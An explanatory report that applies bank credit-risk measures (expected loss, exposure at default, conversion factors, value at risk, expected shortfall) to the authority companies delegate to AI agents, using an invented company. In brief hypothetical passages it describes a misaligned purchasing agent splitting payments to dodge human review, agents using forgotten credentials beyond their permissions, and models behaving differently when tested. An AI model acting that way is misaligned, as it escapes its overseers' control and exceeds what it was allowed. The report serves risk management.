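# Bank credit-risk measures applied to authority delegated to AI agents

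## How banks measure possible losses, and what is handed to AI agents

Credit risk is the risk that a borrower does not repay a loan. Banks measure it by combining how much a borrower owes with how likely the borrower is to default, and supervisors require banks to keep enough of their own money to survive a bad year. Companies that use AI agents have a comparable problem. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by making payments or changing code. To be useful, it needs some authority, such as a budget, a set of passwords or the right to approve refunds. The company cannot be certain how the agent will use that authority, so it needs some idea of what it could lose. Bank credit-risk measures offer a way to combine the size and likelihood of a loss, provided they fit the case.

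### How a bank counts the risk in a loan

The standard account of the arithmetic is the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). The committee, a body of central banks and bank supervisors that sets international rules on capital, works from three quantities. The probability of default (PD) is the average percentage of borrowers of a given quality who default in the course of a year. The exposure at default (EAD) is the amount outstanding when the borrower defaults, including whatever the borrower is likely to draw from an unused credit line before then. The loss given default (LGD) is the percentage of that exposure that the bank does not get back, after it has sold any collateral and pursued the debt. Their product is the expected loss:

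expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

For a loan of $1m with a PD of 2% and an LGD of 40%, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.40 × $1m = $8,000 a year.

The bank will lose either nothing or about $400,000 on this loan. The $8,000 is an average across many such loans. If the bank has made 1,000 of them, about 20 borrowers default in an ordinary year and the bank loses about $8m. Banks treat this loss as a cost of doing business. They cover it through the interest they charge (here, 0.8 percentage points of it) and through provisions, which are sums set aside out of income for loans they expect to go bad.

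Suppose a recession triples defaults, so that 60 borrowers fail and the bank loses $24m. Pricing and provisions cover $8m. The other $16m is an unexpected loss: the bank knows such years will come but cannot know when, or how bad they will be. The bank absorbs this loss with its capital, which is roughly the part of its funds that belongs to its owners and is not owed to depositors or other lenders. If losses use up that capital, the bank is insolvent.

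No bank holds enough capital to survive every borrower defaulting at once. The Basel Committee considers that event highly unlikely and regards holding capital against it as economically inefficient, because the money could earn a return elsewhere. Supervisors choose a small chance of insolvency that they will accept over a year, then set capital to cover losses up to the level that should be exceeded only with that probability. This level is called the value at risk. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the current rulebook's chapter on the internal ratings-based approach, lets banks with supervisory approval use their own estimates of probability of default (PD), loss given default (LGD) and exposure at default (EAD). The resulting capital requirement covers only unexpected losses, and a separate chapter deals with expected losses.

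An ordinary company has no supervisor to set its capital, but there is still a limit to the losses it can survive. This loss-absorbing capacity is made up of its cash, its owners' equity and whatever it could borrow quickly. In what follows, it takes the place of a bank's capital.

### The authority that companies give to agents

Delegated authority means the money, systems and decisions that an agent can affect before a person can stop it. A payment card is the most literal example. Mercury (2026), a financial technology company that serves businesses, announced in August that its customers could issue dedicated cards to agents. According to its help page, *Agent cards*, an agent can fetch the card number and pay at an online checkout with no person involved. Only a human can create such a card or raise its limit, and Mercury tells customers that these rules together "cap your maximum exposure".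 "Exposure" is a credit term, and it is accurate for a card because the agent cannot spend more than the limit.

Cards are a small part of the authority given to agents. The consultancy EY and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders and published the results in December 2026. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. At 21% of organisations agents could initiate financial transactions, and at 19% they could sign and execute contracts. Only 65% of respondents said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. Where they cannot, exposure is greater than the agent's permissions suggest, because the agent can keep acting until someone stops it.

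The trend towards giving agents more authority is not uniform. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reported on two surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents either allowed agents to make certain changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August, the share was 56%. Such a steep fall in one month may partly reflect who responded, but it suggests that companies are still adjusting how much authority they give agents.

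Usage data are less alarming than surveys. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through software, from customers of its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these classifications, and the data run only to early 2026. The research also found that more experienced users gave agents more authority. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it work without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had not stopped watching. Banks similarly raise a customer's credit limit after some years of punctual payment.

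### Misalignment in the place of default

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, a purchasing agent meant to keep a factory supplied might have learned in training to aim for closing orders quickly. If large payments have to wait for a reviewer, the agent might split one into several small payments to avoid the review. An agent that misreads an invoice and pays it twice has made an ordinary mistake, and one that obeys instructions a fraudster hid in an email has fallen for an attack. Neither of these agents is misaligned, though the company may lose the same amount in all three cases.

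Some risk of misalignment need not rule out delegation. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating a particular kind of problem is justified when the agent's greater accuracy or wider reach makes up for the difference in values. Similarly, a bank lends to borrowers who might default if the return justifies the risk, and it limits the amount.

Under the proposal tested here, delegated authority is the exposure and a seriously misaligned action is the default. PD is the chance that an agent takes such an action within a year. LGD is the share of the damage that remains after the company has undone what it can, for example by recalling a payment or restoring a backup. An underlying flaw does not count as a default on its own. A model could carry an unintended aim for months without acting on it, much as a firm can be beyond rescue well before it misses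 a payment.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) have published a version of this proposal in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System and write in a personal capacity. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by a "blast radius", meaning how far the agent can reach. The probability covers both misalignment and attacks by outsiders, which they consider the main source of extreme losses. They calculate it as 1 − (1 − h)^T, the chance of at least one harmful action in T attempts when each carries a chance h. For example, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, has a yearly probability of about 0.1%. At 100,000 actions a year, the probability is nearly 10%. Nagaraj and Lee describe their own numerical parameters as illustrative, so the monograph provides a way to calculate the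 risk but no estimate of its actual size.

Nagaraj and Lee raise the two main doubts about the proposal. The first is correlated failure. A bakery and a dental practice that borrow from the same bank will mostly fail for separate reasons, so a bank with thousands of such customers can rely on the failures to average out. That assumption is weaker in a recession but still partly holds. A hundred agents that run on one AI model have far more in common than a hundred borrowers in one recession, because every agent shares the model's flaws. Nagaraj and Lee compare banking concepts with their agent counterparts, and diversification is among the few that do not carry over at all.

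The other doubt is about the lack of loss history. Banks estimate PD from long records of borrowers who did and did not repay. For agents, Nagaraj and Lee call the record thin and unstable, because attackers change their methods and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in use. In the EY survey, 99% of respondents reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the previous 12 months that required someone to step in. But EconoTimes notes that the survey did not assess severity, and a bank could not estimate defaults from a count of late payments without knowing how late they were.

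### An illustrative company

The measures can be tried out on a single example, a fictional company whose figures, including the probabilities, are all invented. The company can lose $50m and survive. It runs 250 agents on two AI models, Model A and Model B, and each agent can do a certain amount of damage before a person reviews its work.

| Agents | Model | Number | Reach of each agent before review | Total |
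|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | A | 100 | $200,000 | $20m |
| Coding | A | 50 | $400,000 | $20m |
| Refunds | B | 100 | $50,000 | $5m |
| All agents in active use | | 250 | | $45m |

The coding agents also hold unused credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that nobody has withdrawn. These give access to systems where the agents could do a further $30m of damage in total.

Stating all of this in dollars is a simplification that favours the banking approach. Nagaraj and Lee object that there is no defensible way to convert a leaked customer record into a sum of money, and that some harm cannot be repaired however much the company holds in reserve. The objection is weaker for payments and refunds, where the loss is already money, than for the coding agents, whose $400,000 has to represent harms such as outages and lost data.

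Suppose now that each agent has a PD of 0.1% a year and that the company fails to recover half of whatever is at stake, an LGD of 50%. On the $45m in active use, the expected loss is

0.001 × 0.50 × $45m = $22,500 a year.

The purchasing agents and the coding agents contribute $10,000 each and the refund agents $2,500. The total of $22,500 is negligible compared with the $50m that the company can survive losing. If the PD were ten times as high, the total would still be small, at $225,000. A finance director who saw only this total would have little reason to restrict the agents.

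Very different situations can produce the same average loss of $22,500 a year. If the 250 agents fail independently of one another, the company can expect about one incident every four years, costing $90,000 on average. If all the agents on a model fail together, the company loses nothing in almost all years, but each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that Model A's agents cost it $20m, and the same chance that Model B's cost it $2.5m. Only the second situation creates a need for capital resembling a bank's.

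The calculation also leaves out the unused credentials. With them, the agents on Model A can reach $70m. If a single flaw led them to do that much damage, the company would have to recover at least $20m of it to survive.

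## Exposure at default: counting what an agent could reach

Banks have a rule for amounts like the company's $30m of unused credentials, because their customers leave much of their credit unused. A firm with a $1m credit line might owe $400,000 today. If it fails next year, it will probably owe more, and the bank has to estimate how much more.

### Why unused credit counts

The Basel Committee does not let a bank's estimate of exposure at default (EAD) fall below the drawn amount, which the borrower owes already. To this the bank adds a share of the undrawn amount, meaning the credit that the borrower could still use. That share is the credit conversion factor (CCF):

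EAD = drawn amount + CCF × undrawn amount

With a factor of 40%, the firm's EAD is $400,000 + 0.40 × $600,000 = $640,000.

A failing firm has good reason to use whatever credit it has left, because its sales are falling and new lenders turn it away, but its bank has already agreed to the credit line. Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2009), in *EAD Calibration for Corporate Credit Lines*, measured the effect with the Spanish central bank's register of company loans. Of the 696,445 credit lines in their sample, 4,289 belonged to firms that defaulted. On average, these firms drew 48% of the credit they still had unused a year before default, and 76% of what they had unused five years before. Three earlier American studies had found overall averages between 39% and just over 60%. In the last year before default, Spanish firms that had pledged collateral drew 31% of their unused credit, while firms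 without collateral drew just over half.

*Empirical Analysis of Corporate Credit Lines* (2009), by the same three economists, found that firms that had defaulted before used their credit lines less, which suggests that monitoring by the bank restrains them. But according to Central Banking's *Credit lines can amplify stress*, Acharya, Jager and Steffen found that firms draw roughly twice as much when markets are under stress, and that the firms with the weakest credit ratings draw the most. Exposure that grows as default becomes more likely is called wrong-way risk. Where a bank can reasonably expect it, the Basel Committee requires a larger margin of caution in the EAD estimate.

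### The standard factors

Banks that do not estimate the factor themselves take it from the Basel Committee's list. The last column below gives suggested comparable permissions for an AI agent.

| Factor | What the bank has promised | Comparable permission |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Guarantees of a customer's debts; asset purchases that it must complete later | A payment that will go out unless someone stops it |
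| 50% | Performance bonds; backing for a customer's issues of short-term notes | Authority that takes effect only in an emergency |
| 40% | Most other credit lines | Unused credentials that work without further approval |
| 20% | Short-term letters of credit for goods in transit | A budget for one specified delivery |
| 10% | Credit lines that the bank can cancel at any time without notice | Unused access that the company can withdraw at once |

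The 10% factor for cancellable credit is fairly new. It replaced a factor of zero as part of the Basel reforms (Deloitte, 2021). The Basel Committee's *Large exposures*, which limits what a bank can lose through a single counterparty, uses the standard factors with a floor of 10%. That floor mattered more when the capital rules still gave cancellable lines a factor of zero. The Basel Committee also requires banks that estimate their own exposures to count at least half of what the standard factor would give, so a line with a 40% factor counts for at least 20%.

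A right to cancel does little to limit a bank's exposure if the bank cannot use it in time, so the Basel Committee tells national supervisors to look for practical obstacles to cancellation and to consider a higher factor where they find them. The same caution applies to agents, since not every organisation in the EY survey could stop its agents immediately. A company that has never tested whether it could do this has no good grounds for using the 10% factor.

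National authorities may also exempt some arrangements with business customers altogether. To qualify, the customer must apply for every drawing, and the bank must be free to refuse and must assess the customer's creditworthiness immediately before deciding. A permission that an agent can use only with a person's approval each time comes close to this, provided the person examines each request, since approving requests without examining them omits the assessment that justifies the exemption.

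### From credit lines to permissions

To apply the rule, a company first lists which accounts each agent can pay from, which systems it can change, and which other agents it can instruct. The list should record access that works today, including forgotten access from finished projects. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp from an industry foundation, argues that delegated authority fails when an agent acts, not when someone issues the authority. Testing what the credentials open is therefore more reliable than checking a record of approvals.

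The company then values what each agent could damage before a person stops it, which depends on how fast the agent can act and for how long. In the illustrative company, a purchasing agent that can make 20 payments of up to $10,000 between daily reviews can reach $200,000. If reviewers check only once every five working days, the agent's exposure rises fivefold to $1m without any new permission, and 100 such agents can reach $100m. Banks have the same concern but usually more time. The Basel Committee expects them to be able to monitor balances daily, which is frequent enough for a firm that draws on its credit over several months, but an agent could use a forgotten password within seconds.

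Finally, the company adds a share of the dormant permissions. In the example these are the coding agents' unused credentials, worth $30m and all on Model A. At the standard 40% they add $12m:

Model A: $40m + 0.40 × $30m = $52m

Model B has no dormant permissions, so its exposure stays at $5m and the total is $57m. With a PD of 0.1% and an LGD of 50%, the choice of factor has the following effect.

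| Factor for unused credentials | Model A | Model B | Total exposure | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40m | $5m | $45m | $22,500 |
| 10% | $43m | $5m | $48m | $24,000 |
| 40% | $52m | $5m | $57m | $28,500 |
| 100% | $70m | $5m | $75m | $37,500 |

Even at 100%, the credentials add only $15,000 a year to the expected loss. They matter much more to the company's survival, because they raise the reach of Model A's agents from $40m to $70m, and the company can survive losing only $50m. Withdrawing them would bring the reach back to $40m, probably at very little cost, since the company gains nothing from credentials that no agent needs. A bank may have more reason to keep unused credit available, because it may have promised the credit to its customer and may earn a fee on it.

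The 40% factor also needs care because it is an average. A bank with thousands of credit lines can rely on the average because it can expect some failing customers to draw everything and others to draw nothing. If a single flaw affects all the coding agents, they may all use the credentials or all ignore them, so the extra exposure would be $30m or zero, never the $12m in the calculation. The $12m is still the right figure for the expected loss if there is a 40% chance that misbehaving agents use the credentials, but the company should count all $30m when testing whether it could survive.

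There is also no evidence that 40% is the right average for agents. Banks derive their estimates from borrowers who defaulted, and the Basel Committee requires at least seven years of data for companies. Records of well-behaved agents cannot substitute for such data, because a misaligned agent might want the permissions they left unused for purposes that normal work excludes. Wrong-way risk is also plausible, since the aim that leads an agent to misbehave may also lead it to look for more access. Until there is better evidence, a cautious company would use 100% for anything an agent can use without asking.

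If the company can restore a damaged system from a backup, that ability already lowers its LGD. Using the backup to justify a lower conversion factor as well would count the same protection twice and understate the expected loss.

### The Delegation Risk framework

The Delegation Risk Framework, a website on managing AI systems, comes at the problem from possible harms instead of permissions. According to its *About This Site* page, Ozzie Gooen was the main author and wrote it over a few days with substantial assistance from Claude. The site is undated. Gooen calls it exploratory, describes the formulas and numbers as illustrative, and warns that some details may be inaccurate. Its central formula adds up every way in which a delegation could go wrong:

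delegation risk = sum of (probability of each harm × damage from that harm)

"Damage" here covers both exposure and loss given default. Gooen applies the formula to an imaginary research assistant with three components: one summarises papers, one deploys code and one coordinates the other two.

| Component | Harm | Probability | Damage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Misrepresents findings | 2% | $5,000 | $100 |
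| Summariser | Leaks confidential data | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50 |
| Code deployer | Deploys faulty code | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Code deployer | Deploys malicious code | 0.01% | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Coordinator | Misroutes a task | 1% | $2,000 | $20 |
| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 |
| Total | | | | $1,770 |

The organisation in the example has a risk budget of $2,000 a month, and the code deployer alone uses 55% of it. Gooen adds a verifier that catches 99% of malicious deployments, which reduces that risk from $100 to $1. The Delegation Risk Framework gives the new total as $671, but by its own inputs the total should be $1,671, the original $1,770 minus the $99 reduction. A total of $671 would also require removing the $1,000 risk from faulty code, and nothing in the example does that. With the verifier, the system would still use 84% of its budget,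 not the 34% implied by the published figure.

Most of this risk has little to do with misalignment. *Risk Decomposition* divides the $1,770 into $1,276 for accidents and $494 for "defection" (roughly, misaligned action). The coordinator accounts for $404 of the $494, mainly through the possibility that it deliberately grants excessive permissions. Even a perfect check on deployed code would leave $424 of the misalignment risk. The probabilities are invented, but the breakdown shows why a company should identify the type of failure before it pays for a safeguard.

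A budget of this kind limits the average loss, which is a poor guide to the worst case. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Exposure Cascade* describes a board that accepts $5m of "total delegation exposure", by which Gooen means expected harm, and allocates it down the company hierarchy. With the illustrative company's PD of 0.1% and LGD of 50%, a budget of $5m a year in expected loss would let agents reach $10bn, 200 times what the company can survive losing. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quick Reference* advises blocking and escalating an action when risk exceeds the budget, but agents with low enough estimated probabilities would never trigger that rule.

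Other sources use "exposure" differently, which can also cause confusion. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Glossary*, delegation exposure is the full list of possible harms, not a number. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines exposure as the extent to which an organisation's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI. A hospital could depend heavily on an AI model that reads scans while giving it no power to act. The hospital's exposure would then be high by MIT's definition, but its EAD would be close to zero.

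### Where an agent differs from a borrower

A loan agreement sets a maximum, and the bank can refuse to pay out more. Borrowers still sometimes exceed it, for example through unpaid interest or a payment that the bank let through. The Basel Committee requires banks to keep these excesses in their data, and it warns that conversion factors become unstable when a line is almost fully drawn. If a firm owes $99,000 on a limit of $100,000 and then defaults owing $102,000, the extra $3,000 is 300% of the unused $1,000. Banks dispute how to treat such results. The European Banking Federation's *EBF Response to the EBA Consultation Paper on Credit Conversion Factor estimation* (2025) calls estimates above 100% economically implausible in some cases and objects to a fixed factor of 100% or more.

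For an agent, the excess has no natural limit. A coding agent that finds an administrator's password in an old file can reach systems that appear nowhere on the company's list. A conversion factor cannot account for these systems, because it only multiplies the amount already listed. If an agent has no dormant permissions, its undrawn amount is zero, and the factor adds nothing. Adding, say, 20% to everything on the list would help only if unauthorised access tended to grow in proportion to authorised access, and there is no obvious reason why it should. Gooen's example treats excessive permissions as a harm with its own probability and damage, which works only for routes that someone has thought of. As the Delegation Risk Framework acknowledges, developers who do not know everything a system can do cannot list everything it might do wrong.

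Shared assets lead to the opposite error. The company's 50 coding agents can each do $400,000 of damage, which gives the total of $20m. Suppose 20 of them can damage only the same server, and losing it completely would cost $400,000. The total counts that server 20 times, as $8m. The coding agents' true exposure is $400,000 for the server plus $12m for the other 30 agents, or $12.4m.

Whether this distorts the expected loss depends on whether the agents fail independently or together. If the 20 agents fail independently, the chance that at least one misbehaves in a year is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 1.98%. With half the damage recoverable, the expected loss on the server is about $3,960. Simple addition gives nearly the same figure, $4,000, because each extra agent makes an incident more likely. If all 20 fail together, the chance is only 0.1% and the expected loss is $200, so simple addition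 overstates it by a factor of 20. The largest possible loss is $400,000 in both cases. The proper fix is to list each asset once and record which agents can reach it. A lower conversion factor might bring the total closer to the truth, but only by luck. The list should also cover what agents can do in combination. For example, an agent that can register suppliers and another that can pay them could together send money to a supplier that does not exist, even if neither could alone.

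Chains of delegation make the list harder to complete. If a purchasing agent can instruct a coding agent, its reach includes whatever the coding agent will do on request. A conversion factor can help only with links the company knows about. The company could count 40% of the coding agent's reach as a dormant permission of the purchasing agent, as long as it does not count the same assets again in the total. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Delegation Accounting* handles long chains by widening the range around an estimate. It gives a $30 exposure an uncertainty of 20% when one person delegates directly to another and 640% in a complex organisation with hidden connections, but keeps the central estimate at $30. Keeping it fixed is hard to defend, because exposure cannot fall below zero but could be several times higher than $30, so a better central estimate would probably rise with the uncertainty.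 The Basel Committee is more cautious and requires banks to increase the estimate itself when the likely errors are larger.

Some chains exist to reduce risk, as when one agent reviews another's payments. When a guarantee reduces a bank's exposure to a borrower, the Basel Committee requires the bank to record an exposure to the guarantor. By the same logic, if a company counts less exposure to its purchasing agents because another agent checks them, it should record an exposure to the checker. If the purchasing agents and the checker all run on Model A, the company's exposure to Model A has not changed.

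The remaining difficulty, which Nagaraj and Lee raise, is that some harms have no defensible price. A conversion factor cannot help with these, because it only takes a percentage of a price already set. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues avoid this problem in their decision-theoretic account of delegation by defining an agent's "reach" as the set of acts available to it rather than a sum of money. For harms it cannot price, a company can likewise list the acts alongside the dollar total and decide which classes of action an agent may take without a person's approval.

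## Value at risk: the Basel capital formula applied to agents that share a model

To judge whether it could survive a bad year, the illustrative company needs a measure of its worst outcomes as well as its expected loss of $28,500 a year. Banks use two such measures, value at risk and expected shortfall.

### Two measures of a bad year

Imagine 10,000 possible versions of the coming year, ranked by how much the company loses. The 99.9% value at risk (VaR) is the loss that only the worst ten can exceed. The 99.9% expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss across those ten. Suppose the company loses $42m in the worst version and $2m in each of the next 19. The VaR is $2m, and the ES is ($42m + 9 × $2m) / 10 = $6m. If the worst loss were $82m, the VaR would still be $2m, but the ES would rise to $10m.

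For credit risk, the Basel Committee uses the 99.9% confidence level, so a bank's losses should exceed its capital once in a thousand years on average. The committee chose such a high level partly to allow for errors in banks' own estimates of PD, LGD and EAD.

### How the single-factor model works

To calculate VaR, a bank needs to know how much its borrowers tend to default together. Gordy (2002), in *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules*, gives an example in which the economy has a 25% chance of a recession, a 50% chance of an ordinary year and a 25% chance of an expansion. One type of borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting in a recession, 1% in an ordinary year and 0.4% in an expansion. The PD is the weighted average of the three, 1.1%. A bank with thousands of these borrowers should still expect about 2% of them to default in a recession, because lending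 to more borrowers evens out their individual luck but not the effect of the recession.

The Basel formula replaces the three states with a continuous scale. It rests on the work of Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, who extended an older idea that a firm defaults when its assets are worth less than its debts. Each borrower has a score for the year, which depends on the value of its assets:

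score = √ρ × Y + √(1−ρ) × Z

Y is the common factor, such as the state of the economy, and has the same value for every borrower. Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The correlation ρ (rho) determines how much the common factor matters. If ρ is 0, borrowers default independently. If ρ is 1, they all have the same score, so borrowers with the same PD default together or not at all. The square roots keep the score standard normal for any value of ρ.

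The formula then takes four steps.

1. Set the threshold for default. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. A borrower defaults if its score is below Φ⁻¹(PD). For a PD of 0.1% the threshold is −3.09, because a standard normal variable falls below −3.09 once in a thousand times.
2. Fix the common factor at some value y. The borrower now defaults only if its own luck Z is below (Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ × y) / √(1−ρ). The probability of that is Φ of the same expression.
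3. Assume a very large number of small loans. Individual luck averages out, so the share of borrowers that default equals the probability from step 2.
4. Choose the bad year. The common factor falls below −3.09 in only 0.1% of years, so set y to −3.09, which is −Φ⁻¹(0.999).

The result is

bad-year failure rate = Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1−ρ))

Multiplying this rate by LGD and EAD gives the 99.9% VaR. The bank then subtracts the expected loss, which it covers in other ways, and adjusts for loans that run longer than a year.

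Losses under this model are far from normally distributed, even though both of its random inputs are normal. For loans with a PD of 1% and a ρ of 0.4, Vasicek calculates that a lender needs capital to cover 11 standard deviations of loss to be safe at the 99.9% level. If losses were normally distributed, 3.1 standard deviations would be enough.

For AI agents, Y could represent anything that affects every agent running on the same model at once, such as an update that changes the model's behaviour. Z would cover what is specific to one agent, including its instructions, its tools and the requests it receives.

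### Choosing the correlation

For companies, the Basel Committee sets ρ between 0.12 and 0.24, using default records from supervisors in the G10 group of advanced economies. Leaving out a term too small to matter, the rule is

ρ = 0.24 − 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD))

This gives 0.23 for a company with a PD of 0.1% and 0.13 for one with a PD of 5%. The correlation falls as the PD rises because weak firms more often fail for reasons unrelated to the economy. Companies with annual sales below €50m get a reduction of up to 0.04, because smaller firms also depend less on the wider economy. Home mortgages have a fixed correlation of 0.15. For large financial institutions, the Basel Committee's current rules multiply the correlation by 1.25, which brings the maximum to 0.30.

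No comparable record exists for agents, and ρ may rise with PD instead of falling. If a company raises its PD estimate because it has found a flaw in Model A, every agent on the model shares that flaw, so the correlation should probably rise too.

The parameter ρ measures the correlation between the hidden scores, which is much higher than the correlation between actual defaults. In Vasicek's example with a ρ of 0.4 and a PD of 1%, the correlation between two borrowers' defaults is only about 0.08. Researchers have measured how often AI models make the same errors, but a company that used such a figure directly as ρ could badly understate its risk.

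### The illustrative company in a bad year

The company has an exposure of $57m, a PD of 0.1% and an LGD of 50%. With a ρ of 0.24, the expression inside Φ is (−3.09 + 0.49 × 3.09) / 0.872 = −1.81. Φ(−1.81) is about 3.5%, so the bad-year loss is 3.5% × 50% × $57m, or $1.0m. The table gives the results for four correlations. The last column gives the chance, under the same model, that more than half of the agents fail in one year.

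| Correlation (ρ) | Bad-year failure rate | Loss (99.9% VaR) | Chance that more than half fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.6% | $0.4m | Practically zero |
| 0.24 | 3.5% | $1.0m | 1 in 7 billion |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | $2.9m | 1 in 160,000 |
| 0.9 | 30.8% | $8.8m | 1 in 1,800 |

The expected loss is $28,500 in every row. Even the largest VaR is less than a fifth of the $50m loss that the company can survive, so the company looks safe on these figures.

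That conclusion depends on a PD that nobody has measured. With a ρ of 0.24, raising the PD from 0.1% to 1% increases the bad-year loss from $1.0m to $5.0m. Raising ρ to 0.9 as well increases the loss to $27.7m. A company that doesn't know which of these values is right can therefore only estimate that the loss is between $1.0m and $27.7m.

The LGD may also be too low. The Basel Committee requires banks to use an LGD that reflects a downturn, when losses would be higher because collateral is often worth less if many borrowers default at once. A company could have similar trouble after a shared failure, because engineers who can restore one damaged system in an afternoon could not restore fifty in the same time. An LGD of 80% would raise every loss in the table by 60%.

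### Why 250 agents are not 250 small loans

The Basel formula lets a bank calculate the capital for each loan separately and add up the results. Gordy proves that this is valid for VaR only if no single exposure is more than a tiny share of the total and one common factor accounts for all the correlation between borrowers.

The formula assumes infinitely many loans, so it understates the capital that real portfolios need. Gordy calculates that, for a 99.5% VaR, a portfolio of 200 highly rated loans needs roughly twice the capital the formula gives. The shortfall is proportionately much smaller for larger or riskier portfolios. Gordy also describes a correction, which raises the bad-year loss for the illustrative company's 250 unequal agents from $1.0m to about $1.25m when ρ is 0.24. Having only 250 agents is therefore a manageable problem. Vasicek likewise found that the formula matched the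 extreme losses of a simulated bank portfolio reasonably well, although the portfolio had only 479 loans and the largest made up 8.7% of the total.

The company's dependence on Model A is a more serious problem. Gordy's result still holds when a group of borrowers has its own shared cause of failure, but only if the group is a trivial part of the portfolio. Model A's agents account for $52m of the $57m, or 91%. Gordy finds no correction for this case as simple as the one for small portfolios. The Basel Committee calibrated its formula to well-diversified banks and leaves supervisors to assess concentrated ones case by case.

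Because of this concentration, the company cannot assign each new agent a fixed capital charge. In Gordy's example, a bank that lends only in the United States gains no diversification by merging with another American lender, but gains some by merging with a lender to European firms. Similarly, an extra agent on Model B would generally add less to the company's risk than an otherwise identical agent on Model A.

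The estimated chance of many agents failing together also depends on the shape of the common factor's distribution. With a ρ of 0.24, close to what Basel would assign to a company with this PD, more than half of the agents would fail in the same year about once in seven billion years. That figure assumes that the common factor follows a bell curve, under which very extreme values almost never occur. No evidence supports that assumption for agents on a single model, and one faulty update could change the behaviour of all 150 agents on Model A overnight.

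### When all the agents on a model fail together

Suppose Model A has a flaw with a 0.05% chance each year of making all of its agents misbehave, and that the flaw is otherwise harmless. If they misbehaved, the company would lose half of $52m, or $26m, at an LGD of 50%. For simplicity, this example ignores all other losses.

The company loses nothing in 99.95% of years, which is more than 99.9%, so the 99.9% VaR is zero. The ES is the average loss over the worst 0.1% of years. The company loses $26m in half of those years and nothing in the other half, so the ES is $13m. Small changes in the probability have the following effect.

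| Yearly chance of a shared failure | Expected loss | 99.9% VaR | 99.9% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $13,000 | $0 | $13.0m |
| 0.09% | $23,400 | $0 | $23.4m |
| 0.11% | $28,600 | $26m | $26.0m |

The VaR is zero if the chance is 0.09% a year and $26m if it is 0.11%, but nobody could tell from experience which chance is correct.

The single-factor formula has the same defect at high correlations. Gordy points out that when the PD is below 0.1%, VaR rises with correlation at first but later falls, reaching zero when failures are perfectly linked. For the illustrative company with a PD of 0.05%, VaR peaks at $3.7m when ρ is about 0.88, then drops to $0.4m when ρ is 0.99, so the company would seem to become safer as its agents became more alike. The earlier table shows no such fall only because its PD is exactly 0.1%.

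ES avoids this mistake. It also would not fall if the company divided the same authority among more agents on Model A, and Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar floor for any number of agents that share a model. But the company should not treat $13m as a sufficient reserve, because the actual loss would be $20m or $35m, depending on whether the coding agents used their dormant credentials. If the chance of a shared failure were 0.001% a year, ES would be only $260,000, but the possible loss would be just as large. ES is useful for comparing arrangements, but it depends on a probability that the company does not know.

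### How VaR can discourage diversification

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a risk measure should have. VaR can lack one of them, subadditivity, which means that the risk of two portfolios together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks.

Suppose the company could run its whole $57m exposure on one model, or split it equally between two models that fail independently. Each model has a 0.06% chance a year of a flaw that makes all the agents running on it misbehave. The expected loss is $17,100 a year either way.

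| Arrangement | Chance of any loss | Loss if one model fails | 99.9% VaR | 99.9% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.06% | $28.5m | $0 | $17.1m |
| Two models | 0.12% | $14.25m | $14.25m | $14.3m |

If the agents are split equally between two models, a $28.5m loss would require both models to fail in the same year, a chance of about one in 2.8 million. Most people would prefer that arrangement. But the VaR of each half on its own is zero, while the VaR of the two together is $14.25m, so a manager whose bonus depended on a low VaR would put every agent on one model.

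Splitting risks into separate reports can also lower total VaR. Gordy gives the example of a bank that moves a loan with a PD below 0.1% into a portfolio of its own, where the loan's VaR is zero. A company could do the same unintentionally. If 20 departments each relied on a different model with a 0.05% annual chance of complete failure, every department would report a VaR of zero. But if the models failed independently, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 1% a year.

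*Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper, finds that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications and sees no need to adopt a more complicated measure for the sake of subadditivity alone. Gordy's results support this for large portfolios of small loans with one common risk factor, where the VaR of two portfolios combined equals the sum of their separate VaRs. Subadditivity can fail when a few rare, large losses dominate, as they do for a company whose agents run on one or two models.

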